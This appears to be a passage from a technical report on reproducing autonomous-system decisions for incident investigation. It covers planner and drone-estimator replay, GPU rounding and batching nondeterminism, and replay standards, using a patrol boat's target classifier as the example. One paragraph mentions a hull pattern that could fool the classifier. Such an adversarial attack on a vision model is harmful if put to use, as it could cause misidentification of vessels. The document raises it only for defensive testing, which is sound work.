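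- It picks messages from before that time, usually the most recent of each kind. It sometimes picks an older one, because delivery can be slow.
- It never gives the planner an older message than the one used in the previous calculation.
- It runs the planner on the chosen messages and compares the new path with the original.

DeFT reproduced 224,888 of 231,463 planned paths exactly, or about 97%. Rerunning the scenarios without DeFT reproduced between 620 and 1,814 paths exactly each time. Of the 658 scenarios that originally ended in a collision, 471 did so again in all nine reruns. DeFT recovered the faulty plan in all 658, although it replays only the planner, not the collision.

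Huai and colleagues also tried having the planner save its own inputs. This added 50 milliseconds to a calculation that normally takes about 220, a serious delay in a moving car. DeFT adds no work for the planner during the drive and takes about 52 milliseconds per calculation afterwards. Much of that advantage comes from using a log Apollo can already produce. The messages to the planner are small, but recording raw sensor data on the same bus could slow the car's software.

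In a second driving system, Autoware, at least three-quarters of the replayed paths matched the originals exactly. The worst differed by about 10 metres when the differences at every point along the path were combined. Ordinary reruns differed by as much as 1,527 metres on the same measure.

Reconstructed inputs are weaker evidence than logged ones. DeFT failed to match 6,575 of Apollo's paths exactly, and the decision under investigation could be one of those. A planner could avoid the guesswork by logging the serial numbers of the messages it used, which would take a few dozen bytes per calculation instead of a full copy of each message. Neither method would help with an earlier fault, such as the vision software missing a pedestrian, because the planner's replay starts from that software's results.

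### Replaying a drone's estimate of its position

PX4 and ArduPilot, two widely used open autopilots, can rerun their state estimators, which combine data from motion sensors, satellite navigation and other instruments. The replay can show why a drone's position estimate was wrong, but not why other software chose a particular target.

ArduPilot's *Testing with Replay* tells users to switch on a special logging option before the flight. Afterwards, the replay program writes its new estimates beside the original ones, and a script compares them. In an example with a simulated flight, all 30,166 messages passed the check. ArduPilot's developers use the comparison mainly to check that code changes have not altered the estimates. The flight software and the replay program must use the same log format, so an investigator needs to keep compatible versions of both.

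For replay, PX4 requires a log that begins when the autopilot starts, and it supports only one estimator at a time. During replay, it blocks the modules that normally publish sensor data so that new readings cannot mix with the recorded ones. According to PX4's documentation, gaps in the log harm the replay, and the handling of time is unfinished.

In *EKF2 replay not determenistic*, a post on the PX4 forum, a user named Martijn replayed the same log several times and got different results. Switching on lockstep scheduling, which keeps the program's parts in a fixed order, made the replays match each other, but they still differed from the drone's own estimates. Another user blamed shifts in timing and delays in combining the measurements. This was a single report about an unusual test, in which someone carried the drone around indoors by hand. It is still a good reason to compare every replay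 with the original output, since identical replays can all be wrong in the same way.

KEF Robotics, which develops GPS-free navigation for uncrewed aircraft according to MTEC's *KEF Robotics, Inc*, has extended PX4's replay to a second computer. Fairservice and Snyder explain the reason in *Enhancing PX4's EKF2 Replay Module for Deterministic Integration Testing*, a May 2026 conference talk. In some configurations, the company's camera-based software sends position estimates to PX4 and relies on PX4 for the aircraft's heading. An error in either system can therefore affect the other, and replaying only one of them would hide that effect.

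The engineers changed PX4's replay so that an outside program can advance it to a chosen time and then stop it. That program runs the components in a fixed order. The two computers had separate clocks, so the engineers matched position messages that appeared in both logs and used them to calculate the difference between the clocks. They plan to improve the handling of time so that they can test timeouts and failsafes, the automatic responses to problems such as a lost signal.

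## Why the same network gives different numbers on a GPU

A replay of the patrol boat's neural network might give a score of 0.93125 where the log has 0.93127, even with the same camera frame, weights and software. The log may still be complete, because the difference can come from the arithmetic inside the graphics processor (GPU), the chip that runs most large neural networks.

### Rounding and the order of addition

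Computers store most fractions in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. Half precision, a 16-bit format common in neural networks, keeps 11 binary digits. It can store every whole number up to 2048, but only the even ones between 2048 and 4096. The sum 2048 + 1 is exactly halfway between 2048 and 2050, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 2048. The grouping of a sum therefore affects the result:

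(2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048 + 1 = 2048

2048 + (1 + 1) = 2048 + 2 = 2050

Mathematicians call addition associative because grouping makes no difference to the total. Floating-point addition is not associative.

A neural network mostly computes long sums. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products. In a vision network, one value in a middle layer might be the sum of 2,304 products, and the layer computes thousands of such values. To keep a GPU's many arithmetic units busy, the software might split that sum into eight pieces of 288 products, give each piece to a different group of units, and add the eight partial sums.

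Han (2026), in *Mojo*, multiplied the same two matrices (grids of numbers) on an Apple GPU, splitting the work in six ways, and got six different results. When Han repeated an identical call 100 times, the result never changed. A GPU's results therefore change because something alters the order of addition or the rounding, not because the GPU itself is random.

### What changes the result

*Atomic additions* are the most direct cause. Suppose each of the eight groups adds its partial sum to a shared total as soon as it finishes. Atomic addition prevents the groups from overwriting each other's work, but it does not fix the order in which they add their sums, which depends on details such as which group had to wait for memory. According to *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024), any routine in the machine-learning library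 PyTorch that uses atomic operations will give variable output.

Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured this on three NVIDIA GPU models. For five of the six matrix shapes, 50 runs with atomic additions gave 50 different results on every GPU. The sixth shape gave the same result every time, so a developer who tested only that one would have missed the problem. Saving the partial sums and adding them in a fixed order gave a single result for each shape and was about 4% faster.

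In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) tested language models on ordinary, unmodified software and found no cause of run-to-run variation other than atomic additions. One model gave identical results on every run with one routine for unpacking its compressed weights, but its results varied with another routine that used atomic additions. Someone who switched routines to gain speed could make exact replay impossible without noticing.

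*Automatic choice among algorithms* is a second cause. A library such as NVIDIA's cuBLAS has many routines for the same multiplication, and each divides up the sum differently. Cankaya found that the library chooses by fixed rules, based on the matrix shapes, the number format and the library version. The same setup therefore gets the same routine each time, but processing more inputs together changes the shapes and so can change the routine. Han says the device's current state can also affect the choice, which would make consecutive runs differ, but Cankaya's repeated runs showed no sign of this.

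A software update can change the numbers a network produces. Updating CUDA, NVIDIA's software for GPU computing, from version 11.8 to 12.1 changed one language model's internal values by 1% to 5%, while updating from 12.8 to 12.9 did not change them.

Some software times several routines on the GPU and keeps the fastest. Cooper and colleagues ran the same search on three GPUs, and it picked the same settings on all three for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. Repeating the search on one GPU changed the settings for one shape, because two candidates were almost equally fast.

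Compilation can build the choice between implementations of the same calculation into the boat's software. NVIDIA's TensorRT compiles a trained network into an "engine" tuned for a particular chip. NVIDIA's *Precision Control* explains that the builder times the alternative implementations and that system noise can decide between two with similar speeds. Two builds from the same network will typically not give bit-identical results.

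In *Demystifying TensorRT*, Shafi, Rai and colleagues built three engines for each network on each of two small NVIDIA boards designed for vehicles and other embedded uses. Engines built from the same network sometimes gave different outputs for the same image, even on the same board. On 5,000 test images, one network had an error rate of 35.90% on one board and 35.76% on the other, a difference of seven images.

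A finished TensorRT engine should give the same output for the same input, but building one is not deterministic, according to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Two TRT compiled engines that were generated from the same Onnx model*. Investigators therefore need the engine file from the boat, because if they rebuild the engine from the trained network, they will be testing a slightly different program. Developers can reduce this risk by saving TensorRT's timing cache, which records its choices during a build, and using it to impose the same choices on a later build.

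*Differences between chips* remain even if the software performs every step in the same order. Recent NVIDIA GPUs do most of their multiplication in tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers and add several products at once. Their rounding doesn't follow the usual floating-point standard, and NVIDIA has published little about it. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, worked out the rounding rules for 11 GPUs. They fed in numbers chosen to reveal each rounding step, built a software model, and compared it with the real chip on large sets of random inputs until the two agreed.

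A tensor core lines up the products with the largest one and cuts off any digits beyond a fixed position. For 16-bit inputs and 32-bit results, Khattak and Mikaitis found three patterns:

| GPUs | Products added at once | Binary digits kept after the point |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 4 | 23 |
| A100, A30, L40S | 8 | 24 |
| H100, H200, B200 | 16 | 25 |

A sum from Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, shows what one extra digit can do:

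65,504 + 0.001 − 65,504 + 0.001

The correct answer is 0.002. The leading binary digit of 65,504 stands for 2^15, so an A100 cuts off everything below 2^15 × 2^−24, or about 0.00195. Both 0.001s become 0, and the result is 0. An H100 keeps one more binary digit, which lowers the cutoff to about 0.00098. It truncates each 0.001 to about 0.00098, and the result is about 0.0020.

Badash and colleagues report 0 for the L40S and 0.0020 for the A100, but under the rules they recovered, both chips should give 0. They may have mislabelled a chip, or the A100 may have used a different routine.

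AMD's equivalent circuits are also poorly documented, according to *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026), so switching to AMD would not avoid the problem.

For an investigator, the main question is whether a cause can affect two runs on the same machine:

| Cause | Same machine and installed software | Different build, version or chip |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic additions | Can change on every run | Can change |
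| Algorithm chosen by fixed rules | Repeats | Can change |
| Algorithm chosen by timing | Repeats if the software saved its choice | Can change with every new search |
| Tensor-core rounding | Repeats | Changes between some generations |

### When rounding changes a decision

A contact's decision margin is the distance between its score and the boat's 0.90 threshold for targets. A replay can change the decision only if it moves the score toward the threshold by at least that margin.

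A network like this one typically computes a raw total *z* and converts it to a score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

A score of 0.90 corresponds to *z* = 2.197. If the network stores *z* in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only 8 significant binary digits, the nearest values it can store are 2.1875, which gives a score of 0.8991, and 2.2031, which gives 0.9005. The system classifies a contact at 2.2031 as a target. If one rounding goes the other way in the replay, *z* becomes 2.1875 and the system classifies the same contact as a passing boat.

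The fishing vessel scored 0.93, which corresponds to a *z* of about 2.59. That is about 25 bfloat16 steps above the threshold, so a difference of one or two steps could not explain why the software selected it.

Near the threshold, a small change in *z* changes the score by about 0.09 times as much. This gives a rough estimate of how often decisions would flip. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the replay moves every *z* one step up or down at random. Only contacts within one step of the threshold are at risk, and half of them move away from it. The share that flips therefore equals the size of one step in the score:

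| Format | One step in *z* | One step in the score | Decisions that flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bfloat16 | 0.0156 | 0.0014 | 1 in 700 |
| Half precision | 0.0020 | 0.00018 | 1 in 5,700 |
| Single precision (32-bit) | 0.00000024 | 0.00000002 | 1 in 47 million |

Real differences can be larger than one step, because *z* depends on many earlier layers, each with its own rounding. Developers can measure the shift by running several thousand recorded frames on the boat's computer and the investigators' machine. If the largest shift is 0.002, rounding is unlikely to explain any changed decision outside the range 0.898 to 0.902.

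Cooper and colleagues made this comparison for three language models. Here the decision margin is the gap between the raw scores of the top two candidates for the next token. Median gaps ranged from 4 to 19, but about 1% of steps had a gap below 0.1. With 16-bit arithmetic, changing the GPU typically shifted the gap by 0.06. Depending on the model and the test, at least two of the three GPUs produced different text for 31% to 100% of problems.

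The percentages are so high because each answer contains many decisions. If each decision has a probability *p* of flipping, an answer of *L* tokens contains at least one flip with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*

For *p* = 0.001 and *L* = 2,000, that is 86%. With 32-bit arithmetic, the typical shift fell to between 0.00002 and 0.00004, and at most 0.51% of problems differed. Among the narrowest gaps, making the arithmetic ten times more precise leaves about a tenth as many flips, but no finite precision removes them all.

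A flipped decision can then change later ones. A language model generates each token from the ones before it, so one different token changes the input for the rest of the text. In the 16-bit tests, the outputs diverged after an average of 65 to 208 tokens. On the patrol boat, a vessel that drops off the target list leaves the program in a different state for the next cycle, and the software may stop tracking that vessel or switch to another. Logging the original decisions lets a replay continue from what the boat actually did.

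Small numerical differences can also grow without any decision flipping. *Testing GPU Numerics* (2024) describes a program in which a tiny difference in results between an NVIDIA and an AMD GPU grew with each pass through a loop until the final results differed significantly. This happened with only one of ten random inputs.

Numerical differences can also shrink as they pass through a network. In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) ran a small image classifier with two sets of routines on the same processor. After the first layer, the results agreed on an average of 2.6 of 23 binary digits. At the output, they agreed on about 15, because later layers discarded many of the differences.

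Investigators should rule out an unrecorded input before attributing different results to GPU arithmetic. Among the models that Cooper and colleagues tested, one automatically included the date in its instructions. When a set of tests ran past midnight, the date changed, and GPUs that would otherwise have given the same results gave different ones on up to 37.6% of problems.

### Preventing the differences

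Adding integers involves no rounding, so the order of the additions does not affect the result as long as the total does not overflow. Developers can convert a trained network to 8-bit integers, from −128 to 127, and add the products in a 32-bit total, which has room for about 131,000 of them.

Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra tested this on four Raspberry Pi computers, which use ARM processors rather than NVIDIA GPUs. With ordinary 32-bit floating point, switching the set of routines on one computer changed the numerical output for all 1,000 test images, but no labels changed. With 8-bit integers, the outputs were byte-for-byte identical across all four computers and both sets of routines.

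Two larger networks also gave identical outputs for 500 images on two different ARM processors. The timings suggested that the processors used different instructions, but the researchers did not confirm this directly.

The integer versions of the larger networks ran 2.7 and 5 times faster on the newer processor, but they labeled 8.0% and 6.8% of the images differently from the floating-point versions. Developers therefore have to convert a network before they test and approve it. An investigator who converts it after an incident will be examining a network that makes some different decisions.

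The method can also fail on some Intel-type processors, where one common instruction adds two products and caps the sum at 32,767. For example, 200 × 90 + 210 × 90 is 36,900, but the instruction returns 32,767. Different routines pair the products differently, so they lose different amounts. Newer Intel instructions avoid this step.

If a network needs floating point, developers can fix the order of addition. Cooper and colleagues wrote routines that avoid tensor cores, use only operations that the floating-point standard defines exactly, and add partial sums in an order that depends only on the matrix shape. In seven test cases, the results were bit-identical on all three GPUs. The text was the same on every GPU in eleven of twelve combinations of language model and test. In the twelfth, the text differed on one problem because of a step whose order the researchers had not fixed.

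Whole runs were 1.2 to 3.1 times faster than with the previous method, which used 32-bit arithmetic but let NVIDIA's library choose the order. But individual multiplications took 2.4 times as long as on tensor cores for small batches and 5.6 times as long for large ones. That might be too slow for a boat that has to process four cameras in real time.

The deterministic modes built into machine-learning software are easier to switch on but cover less. PyTorch's mode selects routines that repeat their results. According to Han, this mode typically makes a program two to five times slower and stops it with an error if an operation has no such routine. *EigenAI* states that these modes cover only some operations. They also do not make different chips produce the same results. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra note that NVIDIA's documentation for cuDNN, its neural-network library, does not guarantee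 bit-exact results across chip generations.

### Repeating the boat's own arithmetic

The simplest way to repeat the original arithmetic is to keep an identical spare computer. Cankaya ran the same language models on the same type of card, rented from two cloud companies, and got identical bits. The chip model, weights, software versions, number of inputs processed together and division of work among chips all had to match. A spare cannot reliably reproduce the results of atomic additions, because even the original computer may not repeat them.

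The fleet needs one spare computer for each hardware version, and keeping spares does not slow the boats down. A spare should have the same engine file as a boat's computer, and technicians should compare the two on recorded frames before the first patrol. Otherwise, if they disagree after an incident, nobody will know whether they ever agreed. This check is especially important for a small onboard computer running a vision network because Cankaya's evidence comes from data-centre GPUs running language models.

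If no working spare is left, investigators may be able to imitate the GPU in software. Badash and colleagues did this for the tensor cores in three generations of NVIDIA GPUs. Their program's results matched those of the real chips bit for bit on 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices. It does not yet cover complete networks, or the convolutions that many vision networks use to scan an image.

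Cankaya emulated a complete pass through a language model with 4 billion weights. The emulator had to reproduce the order of addition in each routine, the way the compiler merged operations, and the chip's approximations of functions such as exponentials. One of those functions needed a 4-gigabyte table of results. In a separate test of one of the model's most complex parts, all 71 million values matched the GPU's. The emulator does not cover some of NVIDIA's proprietary routines for the H100 generation.

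Emulation is slow. The program that Badash and colleagues wrote took 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro processor to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, which is roughly 1.4 billion multiplications per second. At that rate, a vision network that needed 4 billion multiplications per frame would take about three seconds per frame. Investigators could easily check the few frames behind the fishing-vessel decision, but checking an eight-hour patrol with four cameras at ten frames per second would take one such processor about 40 days.

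## Why parallel and batched inference changes the result

Investigators can run the boat's engine file and camera frames on a spare computer with the same chip and still get a slightly different score for the fishing vessel. This can happen if the boat scored the vessel together with two other contacts and the investigators score it alone.

### How the size of a batch changes a sum

A batch is a group of inputs that a network processes together. Batching saves time because the GPU can fetch each weight from memory once and use it for every input in the group. Mathematically, the inputs do not affect one another, but a GPU routine (a kernel) often divides its work according to the number of inputs.

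Suppose a GPU has 24 groups of arithmetic units and each input needs one long sum. With 30 inputs, every group has at least one sum to compute, so the routine can leave each sum whole. With 3 inputs, 21 groups would sit idle if each sum stayed whole, so the routine splits each sum into eight pieces and adds the partial sums at the end.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, illustrate this with a sum of four numbers. For a batch of one, two processors each add half of the numbers. For a batch of four, each processor takes whole sums and adds them from left to right. In half precision, the numbers 2048, 1, 1 and 1 then give different totals:

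Batch of one: (2048 + 1) + (1 + 1) = 2048 + 2 = 2050

Batch of four: ((2048 + 1) + 1) + 1 = 2048

An operation is *batch-invariant* if an input's result is bit-for-bit identical regardless of the batch's size, the other inputs in it and the input's position. Zhao and colleagues distinguish this from the weaker *position invariance*, which requires only that an input's result stay the same when it moves within a batch of fixed size. They found that most standard routines in language models are position-invariant but not batch-invariant.

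Batch size usually matters more than the batch's contents. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains that an input's sums contain only its own numbers. The other inputs affect the result only by changing how the routine divides the work.

### The Thinking Machines Lab analysis

Language models often give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, a setting that always picks the highest-scoring token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) rejects the usual explanation for this, which is that GPU threads finish in an unpredictable order and so add numbers in a different order each time.

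The lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time. Timing affects the result when a routine uses atomic additions, but a language model normally uses none when it generates text. A server would repeat its answers if it received exactly the same requests in the same batches. A user cannot control the batches, because their size depends on how many other people are using the server.

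To measure the effect, the lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 gave it as "New York City".

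The lab then rewrote the three kinds of operation that add up long lists of numbers:

- *Normalisation* rescales a list of numbers by their average size. The new routine keeps each input's sum on one processor core, even if a small batch leaves other cores idle.
- *Matrix multiplication* normally uses different instructions for small and large batches. The new routine uses one configuration for every size, which made it about 20% slower than NVIDIA's library.
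- *Attention* combines information from all the earlier tokens, so its sums grow with the text and often need splitting. The usual method might divide 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250, but the number of pieces depends on how busy the GPU is. The new method fixes the size of a piece instead, giving three pieces of 256 and one of 232 every time.

With these routines, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after the lab improved its attention routine.

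Results can also vary when the batch size is fixed. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompt alone on an H100 several times and got different texts with NVIDIA's default attention routine. The runs were identical when they switched that routine off. They did not establish why it varied, so an investigator should first check that the software gives repeatable results with the batch held fixed.

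### Cheaper deterministic serving

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, adopted the lab's approach. SGLang's deterministic mode slows every request in the batch. When Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together, only one of which needed a repeatable answer, the mode cut output from 931 tokens per second to 415.

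Researchers proposed several methods in 2026 that need less computation. Gond and colleagues let the server generate text at full speed, then recompute the protected request's tokens in groups of a fixed size. If a token differs, the server keeps the text before it, substitutes the recomputed token and continues from there. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone, then pad every later batch to the same size with dummy entries. Qi and colleagues also fix the batch's dimensions, but they let prompts share a batch.

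Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Detent* that many fast routines are already batch-invariant. Results differ when the server switches routines as the batch changes. Their software fixes the settings that control the choice of routine before the server starts work.

| Method | Measured cost compared with ordinary serving | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Gond and colleagues | Within 3% of full output when 1 request in 11 needed protection | Cost rises with the share of protected requests |
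| Zhao and colleagues | 32.6 milliseconds instead of 19.4 for one generation step | Wastes work when few requests are active |
| Qi and colleagues | 5.4% to 6.9% more time | Batch size must stay fixed |
| Xin and colleagues | 4% to 17% more time per token | Speed depends on tuning for the expected traffic |

The tests used different models and workloads, so we can't rank the methods by their slowdowns. The tests do show that a server can now produce repeatable answers without losing half its speed. With all four methods, the replay must still use the same model, software and type of GPU as the original run.

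### A fixed seed does not always fix the image

In November 2026, Conde, Qi and colleagues tested the same problem in text-to-image models (*Reproducible by Seed?*). They generated each image alone and again in a batch, usually of eight, with the same prompt and seed. The study covered six models and three types of GPU.

Repeating a run exactly, including its batch, produced the same image bit for bit, but running a prompt in a batch instead of alone changed nearly every image. The exception was HiDream-O1, whose images stayed identical at two of the three precisions tested.

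The size of the change varied greatly between models. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, FLUX 3 Klein scored 0.999 in 16-bit arithmetic, too small a difference to see. Two models that build an image token by token, as a language model writes text, averaged about 0.6 and 0.4 over 100 prompts. Most of the changed images were still reasonable pictures of what the prompt described. Some were wrong, including a scoreboard whose digits were correct when the model generated it alone but corrupted when generated in a batch.

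Conde and colleagues also changed the other prompts in the batch and their order while keeping the batch size at eight. For the four test prompts they tried on one model, this did not change the image, although each image differed from the one generated alone. Position invariance predicts this result.

The study did not include image classifiers like the boat's. But in one model, the first operation to give a different result was a convolution. Many vision networks also use convolutions, so the boat's developers should test for the same effect.

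### On board, the batch is what the boat can see

Suppose the boat's software cuts an image of each contact out of the camera frames and scores all the images in one batch. On the evening of the incident, the batch contains images of the fishing vessel, a ferry and a buoy. If a yacht had also come into view, the batch would have grown from three images to four, and the routines might have divided their sums differently. The fishing vessel's score could then have changed from 0.93127 to 0.93125, even though its own image was the same.

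The boat's recorder can easily capture what is needed, because every image in the batch came from the boat's own cameras. If it already stores the frames, it only needs to add which contacts were in each batch, their order, where the software cropped each image, and any dummy entries. These additions take a few dozen bytes per cycle. The investigators can then rebuild the batch of three and run it on the spare computer.

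They need to take the same care when they change an input. If they delete the ferry's image to see whether it influenced the score, they also change the batch size. Replacing it with a blank image keeps the batch size at three, so any difference in the score comes from the ferry's image.

The ferry's image could change how the software stores the fishing vessel's values if the network uses 8-bit numbers and chooses their scale from the largest value in the batch. Suppose the largest value is 1.0 and the software divides the range from 0 to 1.0 into 127 steps. It then stores a value of 0.300 from the fishing vessel's image as 38 steps, or 0.299. If a bright reflection on the ferry raises the largest value to 4.0, each step becomes four times as large, and the software stores the same 0.300 as 10 steps, or 0.315. Xin and colleagues warn about such shared scales in an 8-bit floating-point format,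 and Conde and colleagues found one that contributed to the changes in an image model. Integer arithmetic would not remove the problem unless the developers also fixed the scale in advance or set it separately for each image.

Developers can also avoid the issue by scoring each contact alone. In the tests by Conde and colleagues, images generated alone always repeated exactly on the same GPU. If that is too slow, the software can pad every batch to a fixed size, such as 16 images. This wastes computation on a quiet evening, but the boat's computer has to be fast enough for a crowded harbour anyway.

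### On a shared server, the batch belongs to other people

A headquarters might use a language model on a shared server to summarise reports about the fishing vessel and recommend what to do. The server batches the headquarters' requests with other users' requests, and the batch can change at every token as new requests arrive and old ones finish. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stochastic CHAOS* that the server may be deterministic if the whole batch counts as its input, while each user still sees unpredictable results.

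The differences can affect what a system does. Qi and colleagues gave a model 188 requests that required a function call, which is an instruction that makes another program act. Changing the batch changed the function call for two of them. Xin and colleagues gave a model 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. The wording changed for 790 problems and the final answer for 33. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the problem is worse in reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning.

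An investigator may never obtain the other requests in the batch, because they could belong to another unit or an ally, carry a higher classification, or have been deleted by the operator. With position-invariant routines, the operator could log only the number and lengths of the requests at each step, and the investigator could fill the batch with dummy text of the same lengths.

This would fail if the requests share a numerical scale. It could also fail in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network. Qi and colleagues note that if those parts can accept only a limited number of tokens, one user's request can interfere with another's. A military user who needs exact replay should therefore require batch-invariant serving in advance or run the model on a server that nobody else uses.

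### Letting others run the calculation again

*EigenAI* describes a service whose operator publishes an encrypted copy of each request and answer, with a signed receipt. Anyone can challenge an answer. A group of checkers then decrypts the request inside protected hardware, reruns it and compares the bytes of the two answers. The operator loses money from its own deposit unless at least two-thirds of the checkers, weighted by the money they have deposited, confirm the original answer.

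This works only if the operator and the checkers use the same GPU model, the same driver and an identical software package. The service replaces NVIDIA's main multiplication routines with its own, which add numbers in a fixed order and never use atomic additions. Its developers also require error-correcting memory, because faulty memory made some of their test results vary.

Every hash matched in 10,000 runs on two H100 machines with deterministic routines, which added about 1.8% to the time for an answer. No hashes matched between an A100 and an H100. The hashes covered the model's raw scores as well as its text, so differences of about one part in ten million were enough to cause a mismatch even when the text was the same.

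The developers also varied the batch size by 20% in either direction and saw no change. This is a weak test of batch invariance, because a busy server's batch can grow from one request to hundreds. A military buyer should repeat the test over the full range of loads expected on the server.

### The case against determinism

Joshi and colleagues object that deterministic inference hides how a model behaves. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and a tester who sees only one answer per prompt learns little about the rest. They report that such testing underestimates rare but dangerous outputs, and that models that look reliable on a standard prompt often fail when someone rewords it.

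This is a good argument against testing a model with a single answer, but exact replay does not limit a tester to one. A tester can run the same prompt with thousands of different seeds, then replay any of those runs to examine what happened. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who tries 3,000 seeds has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Deterministic servers can already replay randomly sampled answers. Users of EigenAI can change the seed and still have each answer checked. Xin and colleagues randomly sampled 512 answers from each of three models and reproduced all of them bit for bit in different batches. Zhao and colleagues tie the random generator's state to the request rather than to its place in the batch, so other users' requests cannot change which random numbers it gets.

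Variation caused by server load is also a poor substitute for sampling. How often each answer appears then depends partly on how busy the server was, so the frequencies do not show the probabilities the model assigned.

Joshi and colleagues are right that determinism makes an attack more dependable once someone has found it. If a pattern painted on a hull lowers a warship's score to 0.85, a deterministic system will give the same image 0.85 every time. Rounding differences would not protect the boat, because they are far too small to bring the score back above 0.90. The boat's developers would have to test many altered images to find such weaknesses, and exact replay would let them confirm each failure.

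## How exact a replay must be, and what it can show

How closely a replay has to match the patrol depends on what investigators want to learn from it. They need a stricter match to check whether someone altered the boat's software than to find out when the fishing vessel first appeared on the operator's screen.

| Standard | What has to match | What the recorder has to keep | Question it answers |
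|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-exact | Every stored bit | Starting state, software, weights, inputs, random numbers, order of events, batches | Did this software and this record produce this result? |
| Decision-exact | Every action | The same records, plus the original scores | Would the software act the same way again? |
| Same failure, same root cause | The failure and the fault behind it | Full detail for the code most likely to contain the fault, less for the rest | What do the developers have to fix? |
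| Playback | Nothing, because nobody recomputes anything | Outputs and their times | What did the system report, and when? |

A bit-exact replay also needs a computer that reproduces the boat's arithmetic exactly. If every bit matches, the log is very probably complete, because a missing input that affected the run would have changed the result. A mismatch is less informative, because either a forged camera frame or a different driver version can cause one.

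Before making a decision-exact replay, someone has to list which outputs count as actions. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, compared repeated runs of language-model agents on invented financial cases. One configuration reached the same decision in every run on 84% of cases, but made the same sequence of tool calls on only 26%. In one case, a trade with a negative price, the agent quarantined the record in all three runs but called the tool that alerts a human in only one. On the patrol boat, the list should include alerts to the operator, because they could matter as much as the word "target".

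The number of replays matters too. Khatchadourian gives the example of a system that makes one decision 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Three runs will all agree 73% of the time, but eight runs only 43%.

### Same failure, same root cause

In *Debug Determinism* (2011), Zamfir, Altekar and colleagues argued that a replay used to find a fault only has to reproduce the same failure with the same root cause, not every bit or every action. They define the root cause by its repair. If a program crashes because an input is too long for the memory set aside for it, the repair is to check the length first, so the root cause is the missing check.

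Looser replay methods can mislead. Some record only a program's outputs and search for any run that would produce them. Suppose a faulty program adds 2 and 2 and gets 5. The search may return 1 + 4, which also gives 5 but involves no fault. Other methods reproduce only the failure. If a server loses messages because two threads race for the same buffer, the replay may show them lost to network congestion instead, and the developer may conclude there is nothing to fix.

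Zamfir and colleagues examined a fault in Hypertable, a distributed database that lost several thousand rows when several users loaded data at once. The cause was a race condition while rows were moving between servers, but a crashed server or a user's program running out of memory could have caused the same loss. With at least three possible causes, a method that reproduced only the failure scored 1/3 on their scale. A method that recorded the order of threads and the data used by the code that manages the database scored 1, with slightly more recording overhead.

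This evidence is thin because it covers only one fault, which developers had already solved. The researchers also didn't run a replay, but inferred the score of 1 because the fault lay in the recorded code. They did not settle which standard suits forensic work. An accident investigator has more reason than a developer to worry about identifying the wrong cause, because different people would be to blame for a race condition in the boat's software than for a jammed radio link. A recorder that keeps full detail only where its designers expected faults may also miss an unexpected one.

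### What playback can settle

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car's recorded data show that it detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. KQED's *Safety Agency* includes an image of the data playback from 1.3 seconds before impact, by which time the software had determined that the car needed to brake hard.

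Investigators could establish all this without rerunning the software. They would have needed to rerun it on the sensor data to find out whether it would misclassify her again, or whether a newer version would do better.

### Checking the network separately

Investigators can combine an exact replay of the boat's ordinary code with an approximate check of its neural network. They first run the ordinary code on the recorded inputs, supplying the logged score whenever the code would have called the network. The results should match the original run exactly. They then run the network on the recorded frames and compare its scores with the logged ones, allowing for small differences.

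A forged score of 0.93 would pass the first check but fail the second. Supplying the logged scores also stops a rounding difference near the threshold from changing the rest of the replay, so the difference shows up only when the scores are compared. Logging scores for 20 contacts ten times a second, at 4 bytes each, takes only 23 megabytes over an eight-hour patrol.

The parties should agree on how large a difference is acceptable before any incident, or investigators could raise the limit until the result passed. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) defines reproduction using a measure of difference and a limit that are both fixed in advance.

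Karvonen and colleagues set their limit by running the approved model on trusted hardware and measuring how much honest runs differ. Measuring across several types of GPU avoids false alarms but makes the test less sensitive. When they pooled results from two types, they had trouble distinguishing a small change in one model's sampling settings from honest variation. A fleet with two versions of the onboard computer should therefore have a separate limit for each.

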